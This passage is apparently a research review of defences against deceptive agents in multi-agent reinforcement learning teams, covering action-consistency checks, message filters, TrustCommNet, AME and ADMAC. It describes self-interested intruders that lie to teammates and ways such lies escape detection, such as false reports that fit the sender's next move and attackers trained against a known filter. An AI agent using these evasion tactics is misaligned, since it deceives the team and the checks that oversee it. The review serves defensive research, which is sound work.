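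Even if the agents share a policy, a receiver can't reliably check a sender's move without knowing all of the policy's inputs. In the coverage benchmark, an agent's move depends on its own observation and on the messages it has received. A receiver that considers only the observation will sometimes misjudge an honest sender, like the robot at step 4. It could rerun the whole calculation if it had everyone's messages, but once the defence leads agents to ignore teammates they distrust, the receiver would also have to know whom the sender trusts.

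The receiver must also see the sender's actions. Piazza and Behzadan suggest that in very large groups, agents could record only the actions of others within a set radius. This keeps the computation small, but the most useful reports often come from places the receiver can't see. The benchmark's network can carry messages over several hops, so a false report can arrive from a robot that is out of sight. The receiver's trust in that robot would stay at 1 for lack of evidence.

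A third requirement is that the receiver can read the sender's observations, so senders transmit the raw observation alongside the coded message. Designers can also apply hand-written filters to the raw observation, for example to reject a report of a wall where the building has none. Sending it uses more of the channel, though, and leaves a loophole. The check tests the raw observation, but the team's network was trained to use the coded message, so a liar could send a true observation with a false code. Piazza and Behzadan don't describe a step that compares the two. A receiver with the same encoder could close the loophole by encoding the reported observation itself and using the result instead of the sender's code.

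Piazza and Behzadan also assume that a third party, similar to a registration authority, can verify each agent's position. Each agent calculates for itself how much weight to give its neighbours' messages, and a sender that lied about its position could change those weights or make the receiver judge its move from the wrong place. Two successive verified positions also reveal the move between them, even when the sender is out of sight.

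Verified positions may make the benchmark too easy to be a demanding test of theory of mind. An agent in the coverage task observes obstacles and the cells it has covered itself. A receiver that stored every verified position would know which cells each sender had covered, and could reject a false claim about them without predicting anyone's behaviour. It would need the consistency check only for lies about obstacles.

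A simulation can be designed to satisfy all these assumptions, so Piazza and Behzadan's experiments don't show how the defence would perform with mixed policies, partly hidden actions or unreliable positions.

### Lies that fit the sender's next move

Some lies pass this check even when all its assumptions hold. Suppose robot A stands at a junction with open, unexplored corridors to the north and east. It reports that the north corridor is open and that rubble blocks the east one, then goes north. Robot B feeds this report into its policy, which also picks north. The gap is zero, so B's trust in A rises or stays at its cap. B now avoids the east corridor, and A can explore it later.

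If A had gone east straight after the report, the check would have caught the lie. The check can only detect a lie that changes what the sender should do next, and A lied about a place it didn't need yet.

An action carries too little information to confirm a whole observation. An agent in the coverage task has five possible actions. If its report described only ten cells, each free or blocked, there would be 1,024 possible reports. At least 205 of these must lead to the same predicted action, so a liar that had already chosen its move would often have many false reports that fit it. Real observations cover more cells, which makes the problem worse.

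A self-interested agent may act like its cooperative teammates without planning to. Both earn their reward by entering new cells, so they will often make the same move. Piazza (2026), in *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, warns about strategies that appear cooperative while serving other goals. Whether any check of behaviour can catch an agent that deliberately imitates an honest one is a theoretical question.

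Robot B could still catch some of these lies by remembering A's earlier reports. When A returns to the east corridor, it has to report the corridor as open or its move will look inconsistent. That contradicts its earlier report that the corridor was blocked, since rubble doesn't usually clear itself away. Piazza and Behzadan's check compares each report only with the action that follows it. Comparing reports over time would be a natural addition, at least for parts of the environment that don't change.

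### How much theory of mind this involves

The receiver models the sender by applying its own policy to the sender's report. This fits Piazza and Behzadan's view that theory of mind guides the design of a defence but isn't its objective. The defence succeeds if it protects the team, even if its model of other agents is crude. They also mention that a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, could instead serve as a theory-of-mind defence for vehicles that track moving targets. They expect it to be harder to apply when agents have learned their own code for messages.

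The researchers who proposed this check focused on actions because actions are easier to judge than coded messages. A filter that examines coded messages has to learn what normal messages look like, and each message is a long list of numbers. An action is one of a handful of moves, so the receiver can judge it without training another model. The researchers recommend using the check alongside other defences.

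This is a reasonable way to build a defence, but it limits what the experiments can show about theory of mind. If the method works, that is evidence that comparing actions with reports helps in a team that shares a policy. We would still learn little about whether richer models of other agents' beliefs would help.

### An earlier trust model based on observed behaviour

Using behaviour to detect deceit predates this line of work. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings reviewed the field in *Trust in multi-agent systems* (2004) and defined trust partly as the belief that another party will do what it says it will, even when it could gain by not doing so. In a contract, the promise states what the other party should do. Piazza and Behzadan needed a shared policy because their agents report what they see instead of making promises.

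Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos proposed a trust model in *Using trust for detecting deceitful agents in artificial societies* (2000). They objected that many multi-agent systems assumed all agents were benevolent, which is dangerous in an open system that anyone can join. In their model, an agent first estimates whom to trust by watching how others behave. It then adds observations from other agents so that it can adapt quickly when the environment is new or changing.

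The earlier workshop paper *Who can you trust* (1999) explains that these witnesses may have their own motives and may lie about what they saw. It uses a probabilistic method to handle their uncertain testimony. The paper tests this method in a game that represents agents making contracts with one another, and the intended application is electronic commerce. Agents did better when they shared observations and used the trust model to assess new partners.

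Piazza and Behzadan cite the model in *Who can you trust* as similar to theirs in its use of past actions. They describe it as a consensus-based defence and prefer to have each agent make its own evaluation, which reduces the need for outside input. This avoids lying witnesses, but it also gives up the main benefit of witnesses, which is information about moves the receiver didn't see. The consistency check has no evidence about those moves. *Who can you trust* presents its model as a way to do without trusted third parties, while Piazza and Behzadan rely on one to verify positions.

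Open systems create another problem for both approaches. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that an agent can cheat, leave and return under a new identity to escape its record. In Piazza and Behzadan's method, a cheating agent doesn't need a new identity, because trust in every agent resets to 1 at the start of each episode. Keeping records between episodes would prevent this, but an honest agent that the receiver had misjudged would also keep its bad record.

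## Results of the action check in the coverage benchmark

In its main published test, the consistency check protected a team about as well as a simple message filter did. Unlike the filter, it also kept working after further training had changed the team's messages. Piazza and Behzadan present these results as graphs and give no scores in their text, so the text supports a ranking of the defences but not an estimate of how large the differences were.

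### How they set up the test

Piazza and Behzadan ran each of the original three training stages for 6 million steps on the standard coverage task, starting with a team of five agents. They then evaluated the self-interested agent with three cooperative agents. Neither version of the paper explains why the evaluation used four agents instead of five.

The original intruder trained for 40 million steps, and an intruder with only 15% of that training may well tell cruder lies, which would be easier to catch. Piazza and Behzadan also note in the instructions published with their code that they modified the task's configuration file, so it isn't safe to compare their coverage with the original returns.

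The designers compared the check with a team that had no defence, an ideal cooperative team, and a team using a message filter. According to the instructions, they chose the check's threshold for the value gap by running the defence with a range of thresholds and picking one from a plot of the returns. The instructions don't specify whether the intruder was present in those runs. If it was, the designers needed an intruder to tune the check, though not to train it. The results may then overstate how well the check works, because the designers tuned and tested it against the same intruder.

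### A filter that rejects unusual messages

The comparison filter uses a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data. An encoder turns each input x into a short list of numbers z. More exactly, it gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number on the list. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from numbers drawn from those distributions. Training minimises

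reconstruction error + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve around zero for every number on the list. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and it keeps the codes of ordinary inputs close to zero. Nothing in training does this for an input unlike any the network has met, so the code for such an input often lands further out.

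Piazza and Behzadan trained their autoencoder on the original cooperative team's coded messages. For each new message, the filter generates a sample s and rejects the message if the length of s is greater than a chosen constant c. For example, if s has two numbers and c is 2, a message with s = (0.6, 0.8) passes because the length of s is 1, while a message with s = (3, 4) is rejected because the length is 5. The rule measures only how unusual a message is, so a lie that looks like an ordinary message passes.

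### A filter that compares neighbours' messages

Piazza and Behzadan took the idea from Mitchell and colleagues, whose filter is more elaborate. That filter relies on nearby robots seeing overlapping parts of the map, so their messages should agree to some extent. It models this agreement with a *Gaussian process*, which treats the codes from any group of robots as one draw from a joint bell-curve distribution. The correlations in this distribution depend on the robots' relative positions, and a neural network learns them from data.

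The receiver considers three explanations for each message:

- The sender is telling the truth, so its code should fit its neighbours' codes.
- The sender is telling a plausible lie. It describes a scene it could have met somewhere, but one unrelated to its actual surroundings.
- The sender is telling an implausible lie, and any code is as likely as any other.

The receiver goes through combinations of these explanations for all the agents in range, up to a maximum number of liars, and calculates the probability of each using Bayes' theorem. Its confidence in a sender is the total probability of the combinations in which that sender is truthful. The receiver multiplies each sender's message by this confidence before the graph network adds the messages.

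A simplified example shows the difference between the two filters. Suppose each code is a single number, and robot A's own view has the code 1.0. Robot B is next to A, and their codes have a correlation of 0.9 under the model. A truthful code from B would then have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44, while a plausible lie would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the prior probability that B is truthful is 0.9, A's confidence in B rises to 0.97 when B sends 1.2 and falls to 0.0004 when B sends −1.2. The simple filter would treat these two codes identically because they have the same magnitude.

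Mitchell and colleagues first tested their filter on image classification. Six simulated drones each saw a 9 by 9 patch of a 32 by 32 picture and shared what they saw before each decided whether the picture showed an aeroplane or a car. One drone could be an attacker, and Mitchell and colleagues graded attackers by what they know. A faulty agent has no goal. A naive attacker knows the team's encoder and policy but not that there may be a defence. A cautious attacker suspects a defence and keeps its messages within the normal range. An omniscient attacker knows the exact defence and trains against it.

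The table gives the share of pictures that the cooperative drones classified correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Defence | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.502 | 0.549 | – |
| Reject long codes | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.563 | – |
| Judge each message alone | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.733 | – | 0.540 |
| Compare neighbours' messages | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.635 |

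Rejecting long codes is the same kind of rule as Piazza and Behzadan's comparison filter. That filter works well against the naive attacker but hardly at all against the cautious one, whose messages it accepts at full weight. The Gaussian-process filter stops both and limits the damage from the omniscient attacker.

Accuracy also depends on a good guess about the number of attackers. In a group of eight drones, a filter that allowed for one attacker had an accuracy of 0.768 with one cautious attacker, 0.578 with two and 0.522 with three. When the filter allowed for three attackers, its accuracy with three was 0.707.

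Mitchell and colleagues then used the filter in the coverage task.

| Group | Map covered by all agents after 58 steps | Map covered by intruder after 345 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperative, filter on | 70.4% | – |
| Naive intruder, filter off | 44.5% | 43.1% |
| Naive intruder, filter on | 64.9% | 13.6% |
| Omniscient intruder, filter off | 52.6% | 34.7% |
| Omniscient intruder, filter on | 56.5% | 31.0% |

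The filter removes most of the naive intruder's advantage. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, between 64.9% and 70.4%, to the intruder's poor moves rather than its messages. The filter makes little difference against the omniscient intruder, which has learned to send messages that mostly get through. But getting past the filter limits the damage this intruder can do. The filtered group still covers 56.5% of the map against it, compared with 44.5% for an unfiltered group with a naive intruder.

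This filter looks only at messages from a single moment and ignores what the senders do. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that later versions could use earlier messages or, since the cooperative policy is known, check whether other agents' behaviour fits the observations they claim. They expected either addition to leave an omniscient attacker with far fewer options. Piazza and Behzadan tested a behaviour check on its own and described no experiment combining it with a filter.

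### Before and after re-adaptation

Before re-adaptation, the check and the simple filter gave the team similar coverage. Piazza and Behzadan call this the filter's ideal performance, presumably because the filter was tested on messages from the same team it had been trained on. Their intruder had trained against a team with no defence, so it was naive in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, and rejecting long codes works well against such attackers. Similar coverage is a respectable result for the check, which needed no separate model of normal messages.

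Re-adaptation changed the code the team used for its messages. Piazza and Behzadan found that the filter was then ineffective and had started to reject honest messages. They think this was because the new messages fell outside the range it had learned. The action check's performance didn't get worse. They conclude that message filters need more training whenever a team's messages shift, but the action check does not.

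The experiment shows that the check is easier to maintain than the filter, but not that it detects lies better than an up-to-date filter. Re-adaptation training updates the policy and critic that the check relies on, so the check used a current model of the team without extra work, while the filter used an old one. Piazza and Behzadan could have recorded the re-adapted team's messages and retrained the filter on them, which would not have required a new intruder.

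It is also unclear how much the check contributed after re-adaptation. In the original experiment, re-adaptation alone undid the harm from the intruder's messages. If the same happened here, a re-adapted team would have done well with any defence that didn't interfere with it. Piazza and Behzadan's text doesn't compare the check with a re-adapted team that had no defence, so the steady performance they report could be due mostly to re-adaptation.

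### Which mistakes the check made

After re-adaptation, the check made more false positives than false negatives. Piazza and Behzadan describe the defence as prone to distrust "by implicit design".

That may be true, but the counts alone don't establish it. If each cooperative agent judges everyone else in the group of four, it judges two teammates and one intruder. A receiver that decided by tossing a coin would then make, on average, twice as many false positives as false negatives. The check is more prone to distrust than to trust only if the share of cooperative agents it wrongly distrusts is larger than the share of intruders it wrongly trusts, and the text doesn't give those shares.

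Piazza and Behzadan also report an *F1 score*, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of distrusted agents that really are non-cooperative. Recall is the share of non-cooperative agents that the receiver distrusts. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it is 1 when the receiver makes no mistakes.

Suppose that in the first 20 steps, a receiver judges the intruder 20 times and its own two teammates 40 times in total. It distrusts the intruder 12 times and a teammate 10 times. Precision is 12/22 = 0.55, recall is 12/20 = 0.60 and F1 is 0.57. Over the next 20 steps, it distrusts the intruder 18 times and a teammate 6 times, and F1 rises to 0.82. A receiver that distrusted everyone would have an F1 of 0.5, because its recall would be 1 and its precision 1/3.

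The check's F1 score rose during the episode, while the filter's levelled off. This is good evidence that the sender's record helps, because the filter judges each message separately and so should not improve with time. However, a defence that becomes accurate late in the episode may fail to prevent much of the damage, since messages help the team most in the early steps.

The error counts and F1 scores all come from the re-adapted team, which had already learned to cope with this intruder. Figures from before re-adaptation would be a better measure of the check as a test-time defence, because the team needs the defence before it has adapted.

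### Distrust costs very little here

In Piazza and Behzadan's experiment, the team did about as well when the self-interested agent told the truth as when it was silent. A receiver that wrongly ignored that agent's honest messages would therefore have lost very little.

In this task, the gain G from believing a true message is close to zero, so the threshold L / (G + L) from the earlier rule for accepting messages is close to 1. If G is 1 cell and L is 20, the receiver should ignore anyone it trusts less than 95%. The best policy is therefore to be very suspicious, and a search for the threshold with the best return would tend to find one that makes the receiver suspicious. The check's tendency to distrust may come partly from how its designers tuned it.

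Mitchell and colleagues' results show how easy it is to miss this harm in the benchmark. They tried a crude defence in which each receiver takes the median of its neighbours' messages instead of their sum, which discards most of the honest information along with the lies. With no intruder present, a team using the median had covered 50.9% of the map after 58 steps, compared with 71.9% for an ordinary team. After 345 steps, both teams had covered 16.4% of the map per agent, so the harm doesn't show in the results at the end of the episode.

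The results lack an obvious comparison with a team that ignores every message. If that team does as well as the team with the check, the check's ability to tell agents apart has added nothing to coverage.

### The intruder never faced the check

The self-interested agent learned to lie to a team that trusted every message. It had no incentive to make its messages match its actions, since the team didn't compare them. Its policy was fixed when the check was added, so it couldn't adapt.

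Piazza and Behzadan tried to craft adversarial messages themselves and mostly failed. They suspect that it is harder to find a message that changes the actions of all the other agents than to fool a single agent with a standard network. Their failure is only partly reassuring, because the trained intruder had already found messages that misled the whole team. They also don't describe an attempt to find false reports that would pass the consistency check, such as the lie about a corridor that the sender doesn't need yet.

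Mitchell and colleagues' filter looked close to perfect against an intruder that didn't know about it, but lost most of its effect against an omniscient intruder that did. A better attacker might weaken the consistency check in the same way. The check could remain more effective than the filter, because an intruder that has to act on its own reports can't always collect the reward it wants, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

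### What a stricter test would include

The most important addition is an attacker that trains with the check switched on, under the same rules for gaining and losing trust that it will face in the test. If the team rejects all of the attacker's early lies, its messages have no effect and it can't learn to improve them. Mitchell and colleagues solved this in the image task by first penalising the attacker for departing from honest messages, then removing the penalty. The attacker started out trusted and learned how far it could depart from them without losing that trust. They propose judging a defence by the damage from the strongest attack that can get past it, which is a better standard than the share of clumsy lies it catches. *Finding the Weakest Link* likewise argues for testing agents' communication with strong, informed attackers. It adds that a changed action may be just as good as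 the original, so a test has to measure lost reward as well as changed behaviour.

Some runs should include several attackers. The check keeps a separate record for each sender and doesn't assume a maximum number of liars, which could be an advantage over the Gaussian-process filter. But more liars could cause more false positives. An honest robot that believes a liar may go somewhere its own report gives it no reason to go, and its teammates would then start to distrust it too.

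A realistic team also contains honest agents that make mistakes. Piazza and Behzadan's agents always took their most probable action, which made honest senders unusually predictable. A stricter test would add sensor errors, damaged messages and slipping wheels separately, because a robot with a faulty sensor tends to pass the check, while damaged messages or slipping wheels may make an honest sender fail it.

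The team should also include agents with different policies, because the check predicts every sender's move from the receiver's own policy. The benchmark already allows this, because Blumenkamp and Prorok designed their graph network so that each agent can have its own weights. They used this feature to add the self-interested agent to the team. Researchers could use it to train honest agents that move differently, then measure how often the check distrusts them.

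All of this needs a task where agents perform worse when they lose honest messages. Split coverage and path planning are both better choices than standard coverage, and Blumenkamp and Prorok's code is public. Split coverage doesn't necessarily take more compute, since they trained its cooperative team for 2 million steps and its intruder for 15 million, far fewer than for standard coverage. The results should include progress early in the episode as well as the final total.

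Under centralised training with decentralised execution, designers can train and tune the defence with the full map and every agent's actions, but during the test a receiver should judge only the moves it could see. Designers should also choose the threshold and step size with one intruder, test with other intruders, and repeat the training several times. Blumenkamp and Prorok's standard deviations cover 100 test episodes at the end of training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

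The check then needs to be compared with baselines that show its own contribution. One baseline team should believe everyone, to measure the harm from the lies, and another should believe no one, to measure how well blanket distrust works. A third should be told which agent is the intruder, to give the best result that a method of choosing whom to believe could reasonably aim for. A fourth should use re-adaptation alone and be tested against both the intruder it trained with and a new one. If the re-adapted team copes with the familiar intruder but not with the new one, and the check closes that gap, the case for a test-time defence would be much stronger.

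## Experiments with defences that examine the message itself

The action check judges a sender only by its moves, but a receiver can also apply theory of mind to the coded message itself, by predicting what the sender should transmit and comparing that with what arrives. Parada and Angeloudis tested this in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, a 2024 workshop paper, using simulated self-driving cars that share what they detect by radio. Their defence, TrustCommNet, kept the cars' success rate at 97.6% or higher in three driving scenarios while an attacker altered some of the messages. Most other defences that examine messages don't model the sender, so their results give some idea of how well a receiver can do without theory of mind.

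### How TrustCommNet predicts a message

A receiving car i handles a message from car j in four steps:

1. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, takes j's position and heading and predicts the message that j should send.
2. A second network, TrustNet, compares the prediction with the message that arrived and gives j a trust score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, i discards the message and builds a substitute from the prediction and its own observation.
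4. A scheduler decides which cars' messages go to which receivers, and i's policy combines the messages it gets with its own view of the road.

Let mⱼ be the message that arrived, m̂ⱼ the predicted message, ηⱼ the trust score and oᵢ the receiver's observation. The rule in the third step is

message used = f(m̂ⱼ, oᵢ) if ηⱼ < η_trust

message used = mⱼ otherwise

where f is the network that builds the substitute and η_trust is the threshold.

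This is the learned form of theory of mind: the receiver predicts the sender from records of its past behaviour. Unlike the action check, it doesn't require the sender's raw observation, but the receiver must know where every car is. One predictor works for all the cars only because they have the same sensors and encode their observations the same way.

The cars learn through CTDE, and the training minimises the sum of two losses:

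L = L_ToM + L_AC

L_ToM = (1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ≠ⱼ KL( p(mⱼ) ‖ q(m̂ⱼ | φⱼ, hⱼ) )

Here N is the number of cars, φⱼ is car j's position and heading, and hⱼ is the predictor's memory of that car. Minimising L_ToM brings the predicted messages closer to the real ones. Minimising L_AC, an ordinary actor-critic loss, improves the driving policy and the value estimates.

Neither loss directly trains TrustNet to identify false messages. TrustNet could in principle learn to do this from the reward, since a team that blocks bad messages gets more reward. But the score only has an effect through a threshold, so a small change in the score usually leaves the loss unchanged. TrustNet would also need false messages to learn from, and the cars had supposedly never encountered an attacker before the main test. However, the formula for L_AC averages over adversarial messages. If the first round of training included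 them, the cars had already encountered attacks before the test.

The paper also leaves unclear why, in the one episode that Parada and Angeloudis illustrate, the attacking car's trust score rises before its teammates block it, although the rule blocks cars with low scores. Anyone reproducing the defence has to settle both questions first.

### The driving tests

The three scenarios are a highway, an intersection and a lane merge, with random starting speeds, positions and destinations. Each car detects other vehicles within 80 metres and exchanges messages within 60 metres. The team earns reward for speed, for arriving and for avoiding collisions.

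The attacker changes each number in a message by up to a fixed amount, in whatever direction makes bad driving decisions more likely. It does this only when a car strongly prefers one action over the others. Parada and Angeloudis don't give the size of the permitted change, so it is hard to judge how strong the attack was.

They compared TrustCommNet with MAGIC and IC3Net, two methods for learning when and with whom to communicate. Before the attack, all three teams succeeded in over 99% of episodes. The table gives their success rates over 100 test episodes when they first faced the attack.

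| Scenario | IC3Net | MAGIC | TrustCommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 75.5% ± 8.5 | 90.8% ± 6.4 | 99.3% ± 1.2 |
| Intersection | 34.0% ± 12.5 | 52.0% ± 25.3 | 99.0% ± 1.3 |
| Lane merge | 32.5% ± 9.5 | 84.0% ± 12.8 | 97.6% ± 2.1 |

In another test at the intersection, the attacker altered the messages of one to five of the eight cars. TrustCommNet's success rate stayed between 98.8% and 99.3%, and MAGIC's stayed between 41% and 45%. IC3Net's fell from 25.6% with one car affected to 3.8% with five.

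When the teams trained further with the attack present, MAGIC recovered slowly in all three scenarios, and IC3Net failed to recover in two.

MAGIC and IC3Net have no defence against altered messages, so these results show that such attacks can be dangerous and that TrustCommNet as a whole withstands this one, but not how much theory of mind contributes. Showing that would require a comparison with another defence, or with a version of TrustCommNet that lacks the predictor. Parada and Angeloudis also don't report how often TrustCommNet blocked honest cars.

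The result with five attackers is the most surprising. If the defence blocks all five, each car drives mostly on substitutes, which contain only information the receiver already had (the sender's position and the receiver's own view). The team apparently needs very little new information from most of its members.

The sensor ranges may explain this. Cars can exchange messages when they are up to 60 metres apart, and each detects vehicles within 80 metres. At 60 metres apart, two cars share about 53% of their sensor areas, and they share more when they are closer. Other vehicles can block the view, but a receiver can often see much of what a sender would report.

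The undefended teams still fail because their policies learned to rely on messages, and altered messages push them towards bad decisions. Replacing an altered message with a substitute avoids this and gives the policy the kind of input it learned to expect. Cutting the link might not work as well, as the coverage robots that lost their links showed.

Parada and Angeloudis could test this explanation with a simple baseline that replaces every message with a substitute, whoever sent it. If a team using this baseline also succeeded in 99% of episodes, TrustNet's ability to tell good messages from bad would have contributed nothing.

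### A predictable message has little to tell

The more a message tells the receiver that it couldn't have predicted, the harder it is to detect tampering by prediction, and better training can't remove this trade-off. Suppose a message is a single number with a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary traffic. If the sender's position explains 99% of the variance, honest messages typically differ from the prediction by about 0.1. The receiver can easily notice an attacker shifting the number by 0.3, which is three times the typical error. If position explains only half the variance, the typical error is about 0.71, and the same shift is hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

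The receiver detects the attack best when it doesn't need the message. When the message contains a lot that the receiver doesn't know, the attack is hard to detect. Real messages are long lists of numbers, and small shifts across many of them add up, which makes the attack easier to detect. But the receiver can still check only the part of a message that it could have predicted.

This matters more when the sender has its own goals, a case TrustCommNet has not been tested against. In the tests, the attack alters the messages of cars that otherwise drive as before, and it is designed to lower the team's reward. A self-interested car would lie for its own benefit. For example, a car that wants to cross the intersection first might report an oncoming vehicle that isn't there. An honest car in the same place would send the same message if the vehicle existed, so a prediction based on position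 can't rule the message out.

The action check might catch this car when it drives into the path of the vehicle it reported. The two defences rely on different evidence, and a receiver could use both, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

### Repairing messages instead of discarding them

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* also replaces suspicious messages, but it doesn't predict what each sender should transmit. It places a filter between the senders and the receivers. A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a second network, the reconstructor, tries to turn the suspicious ones back into the originals.

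To train the filter, they first train an attacker. It takes over one agent's outgoing messages and learns by trial and error which changes lower the team's return, with a penalty for moving too far from the original message. The agent's other behaviour stays the same. They then hold the attacker fixed and train the filter to maximise, in simplified form,

team return + β₁ × log-probability of the correct labels − β₂ × (original message − rebuilt message)²

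The labels record which messages the attacker changed, and β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each term. The designers know the labels and the original messages during training, but the filter runs without them afterwards.

The reconstructor is also trained on honest messages, which it should return unchanged. False positives therefore do much less harm than in a defence that blocks messages. If the detector wrongly suspects an honest robot, the receiver still gets a message close to the original.

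They tested the filter with three methods of learned communication. In a hunting game, where at least two predators must attempt a catch at the same moment, the attack cut the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in another, and the filter brought it back close to the original level. In an easy traffic task, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and rose to 96.4% with the filter. In a harder version, it fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and rose to 93.2%, but this recovery is less certain because the last two figures have an uncertainty of about 7 or 8 points.

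When the researchers then held the filter fixed and let the attacker train again, the return in the hunting game fell again, by about 30% in one version and 20% in the other. Mitchell and colleagues' filter was also vulnerable to an attacker retrained against it.

### Training against many attackers

To deal with attackers that adapt, *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The defender looks for the policy with the best worst case:

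max over defences of [ min over attacks of E(team return) ]

A small example shows why a mixture of defences can help. Suppose the team earns the following returns.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 10 | 2 |
| Defence B | 4 | 8 |

If the team always uses A, an attacker that knows this will choose attack 2, and the team will earn only 2. If the team always uses B, the attacker can limit it to 4. But if the team picks A one-third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, it earns 6 on average against either attack, even if the attacker knows these proportions.

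The full method, R-MACRL, builds such a table in rounds. In each round, it trains a new attacker against the current mixture of defences and a new defence against the current mixture of attackers. It then adds both to the table, fills in the missing returns and calculates new mixtures.

R-MACRL's expected return was between 2% and 11% higher than a single filter's in all eight settings, including two in which the attacker controlled two of the four agents. Designers have to train many attackers and defences to get these modest gains.

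A reconstructor also needs part of the original message to work from. These experiments penalised attackers for large changes, so an altered message still contained much of the original. If an attacker replaces a message completely, there may be nothing left to repair. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* makes this objection and adds that a useful message must contain something the receiver doesn't know and so can't restore by itself.

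### A guarantee from voting

A receiver may not need to identify the false messages. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* introduces Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), a defence that limits how much any few senders can influence a decision. AME was designed for altered messages, and its guarantee holds however the attacker alters them.

During training, each agent learns to act on its own history and a random selection of k messages. When the agents are deployed, the receiver runs the same policy on every possible selection of k messages, which produces one action per selection. It then takes the most common action, or the median if actions are continuous, such as speeds.

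With N agents, a receiver gets N − 1 messages, of which an attacker has altered at most C. The number of selections that contain at least one altered message is

B = (N − 1 choose k) − (N − 1 − C choose k)

If the winning action has more than B votes, at least one of those votes came from a selection containing only honest messages, so the attacker can't have produced the result alone.

For example, in a team of nine, each receiver gets eight messages, which form 28 pairs if k is 2. If two messages are altered, 15 pairs are entirely honest and 13 are not, so an action with 14 votes is safe in this sense. If three are altered, 18 pairs are affected and the winner needs 19 votes. The receiver can count the votes at every step to check whether the guarantee holds for that decision.

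For continuous actions, the guarantee requires more than half of the pairs to contain no altered message. This holds with two altered messages (15 of 28 pairs) but not with three (10 of 28). The method also assumes that fewer than half of the messages are altered. TrustCommNet does not, so it could still work with five attackers among eight cars.

The guarantee ensures only that some honest selection of messages supports the winning action, which may still be a poor one. The rule that stops a single liar from controlling the decision also stops a single honest robot from doing so, even if no other robot has seen the target. That robot belongs to 7 of the 28 pairs, so its report can win at most 7 votes directly, and the other 21 may outvote it.

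The researchers tested AME on two tasks where agents' information overlaps. In one, nine agents search for food of their own colour and share what they see. In the other, ten distributors share information about customer demand and decide how much to restock. The attacks included random or rearranged messages, as well as messages from an attacker trained to lower one victim's reward. With k = 2 and one or two altered messages, the victim did about as well as it did without an attack. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but an agent using AME still did better than an undefended agent and an agent trained against attacks.

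They also compared these results with an agent that never communicated, a baseline that Piazza and Behzadan's test lacked. Under strong attacks, the undefended agents sometimes did worse than this agent, so ignoring all messages would have been better in those cases.

AME's guarantee would also cover messages from self-interested senders, because it doesn't depend on why a message is false. It wouldn't stop such a sender from taking rewards through its own moves. The guarantee would be hard to apply in the coverage benchmark, where the graph network passes messages over several hops. One lie could reach the receiver inside several neighbours' messages, which would make C larger than the number of liars.

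### Giving each message a weight

AME treats every message the same. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* argues that this wastes what the receiver already knows. If a message places the target somewhere the receiver has just searched, the receiver has good reason to doubt it. The paper's method, ADMAC, uses the receiver's observation and memory to decide how much weight to give each message.

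ADMAC first separates the influence of each message. The receiver calculates a preference for each action from its own memory, then adds a further set of preferences for each message:

v = f_base(h) + Σⱼ wⱼ f_msg(o, mⱼ)

Here h is the receiver's memory, o is its observation and wⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1. A softmax function turns the total preferences v into probabilities. Most communication networks mix all messages together, but this receiver can reduce the weight of one message without affecting the others.

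Suppose a robot's own preferences are 1 for east and 0 for west, which gives a 73% probability of going east. A false report subtracts 1.5 from east and adds 1.5 to west. If the robot gives the report full weight, the probability of going east falls to 12%, but with a weight of 0.1 it falls only to 67%.

A network called the reliability estimator sets the weights. To train it, the researchers replaced some messages with random numbers and others with messages designed to make the best action less likely. The best action here is the one the agent would most probably have chosen without interference. They labelled a message reliable if it gave the best action a higher preference than the average action. They trained the estimator on about 300,000 labelled examples.

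These labels measure whether a message is useful, not whether it is true. An altered message that happens to support the right action counts as reliable, and an honest one that supports another action doesn't. The labels make sense if the aim is to protect the next decision, but they don't show whether the sender is cooperative. ADMAC also keeps no record of each sender, so it doesn't reduce the weight of a robot's messages for having lied at every previous step.

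The researchers tested teams of five in three tasks, with four kinds of interference that they hadn't used to train the estimator. ADMAC had the best overall results, ahead of an undefended team, a team trained against attacks, and AME. AME resisted the attacks to some extent but did badly even without them. The researchers attribute its poor results to its reliance on consensus, which prevents agents from using information that only one teammate has.

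In another comparison, ADMAC received the correct labels instead of the estimator's judgements. This ideal version performed best, and ADMAC with the real estimator came closest to it in tasks where the estimator classified messages most accurately. So ADMAC combines messages well, and the difficult part is judging them.

The researchers acknowledge that false messages are harder to detect when they carry unique information, because neither the receiver's memory nor its view of the scene can contradict them. ADMAC and TrustCommNet check messages against different things, but both have this weakness.

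### Training teams to need each link less

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, changed how the team communicates, not the messages themselves. They noticed that trained teams often rely on a few busy links. With one method, T2MAC, about 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication, so damage to those links could make the whole team fail.

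DMAC trains an adversary to cut communication links between agents. The adversary is rewarded when the team's reward falls and penalised for every link it cuts, so it learns to find the few that matter most. The team then trains again while the adversary cuts links, and learns to spread its communication more evenly. In a StarCraft task with nine agents, the standard deviation in how often the team used each link fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while average use hardly changed.

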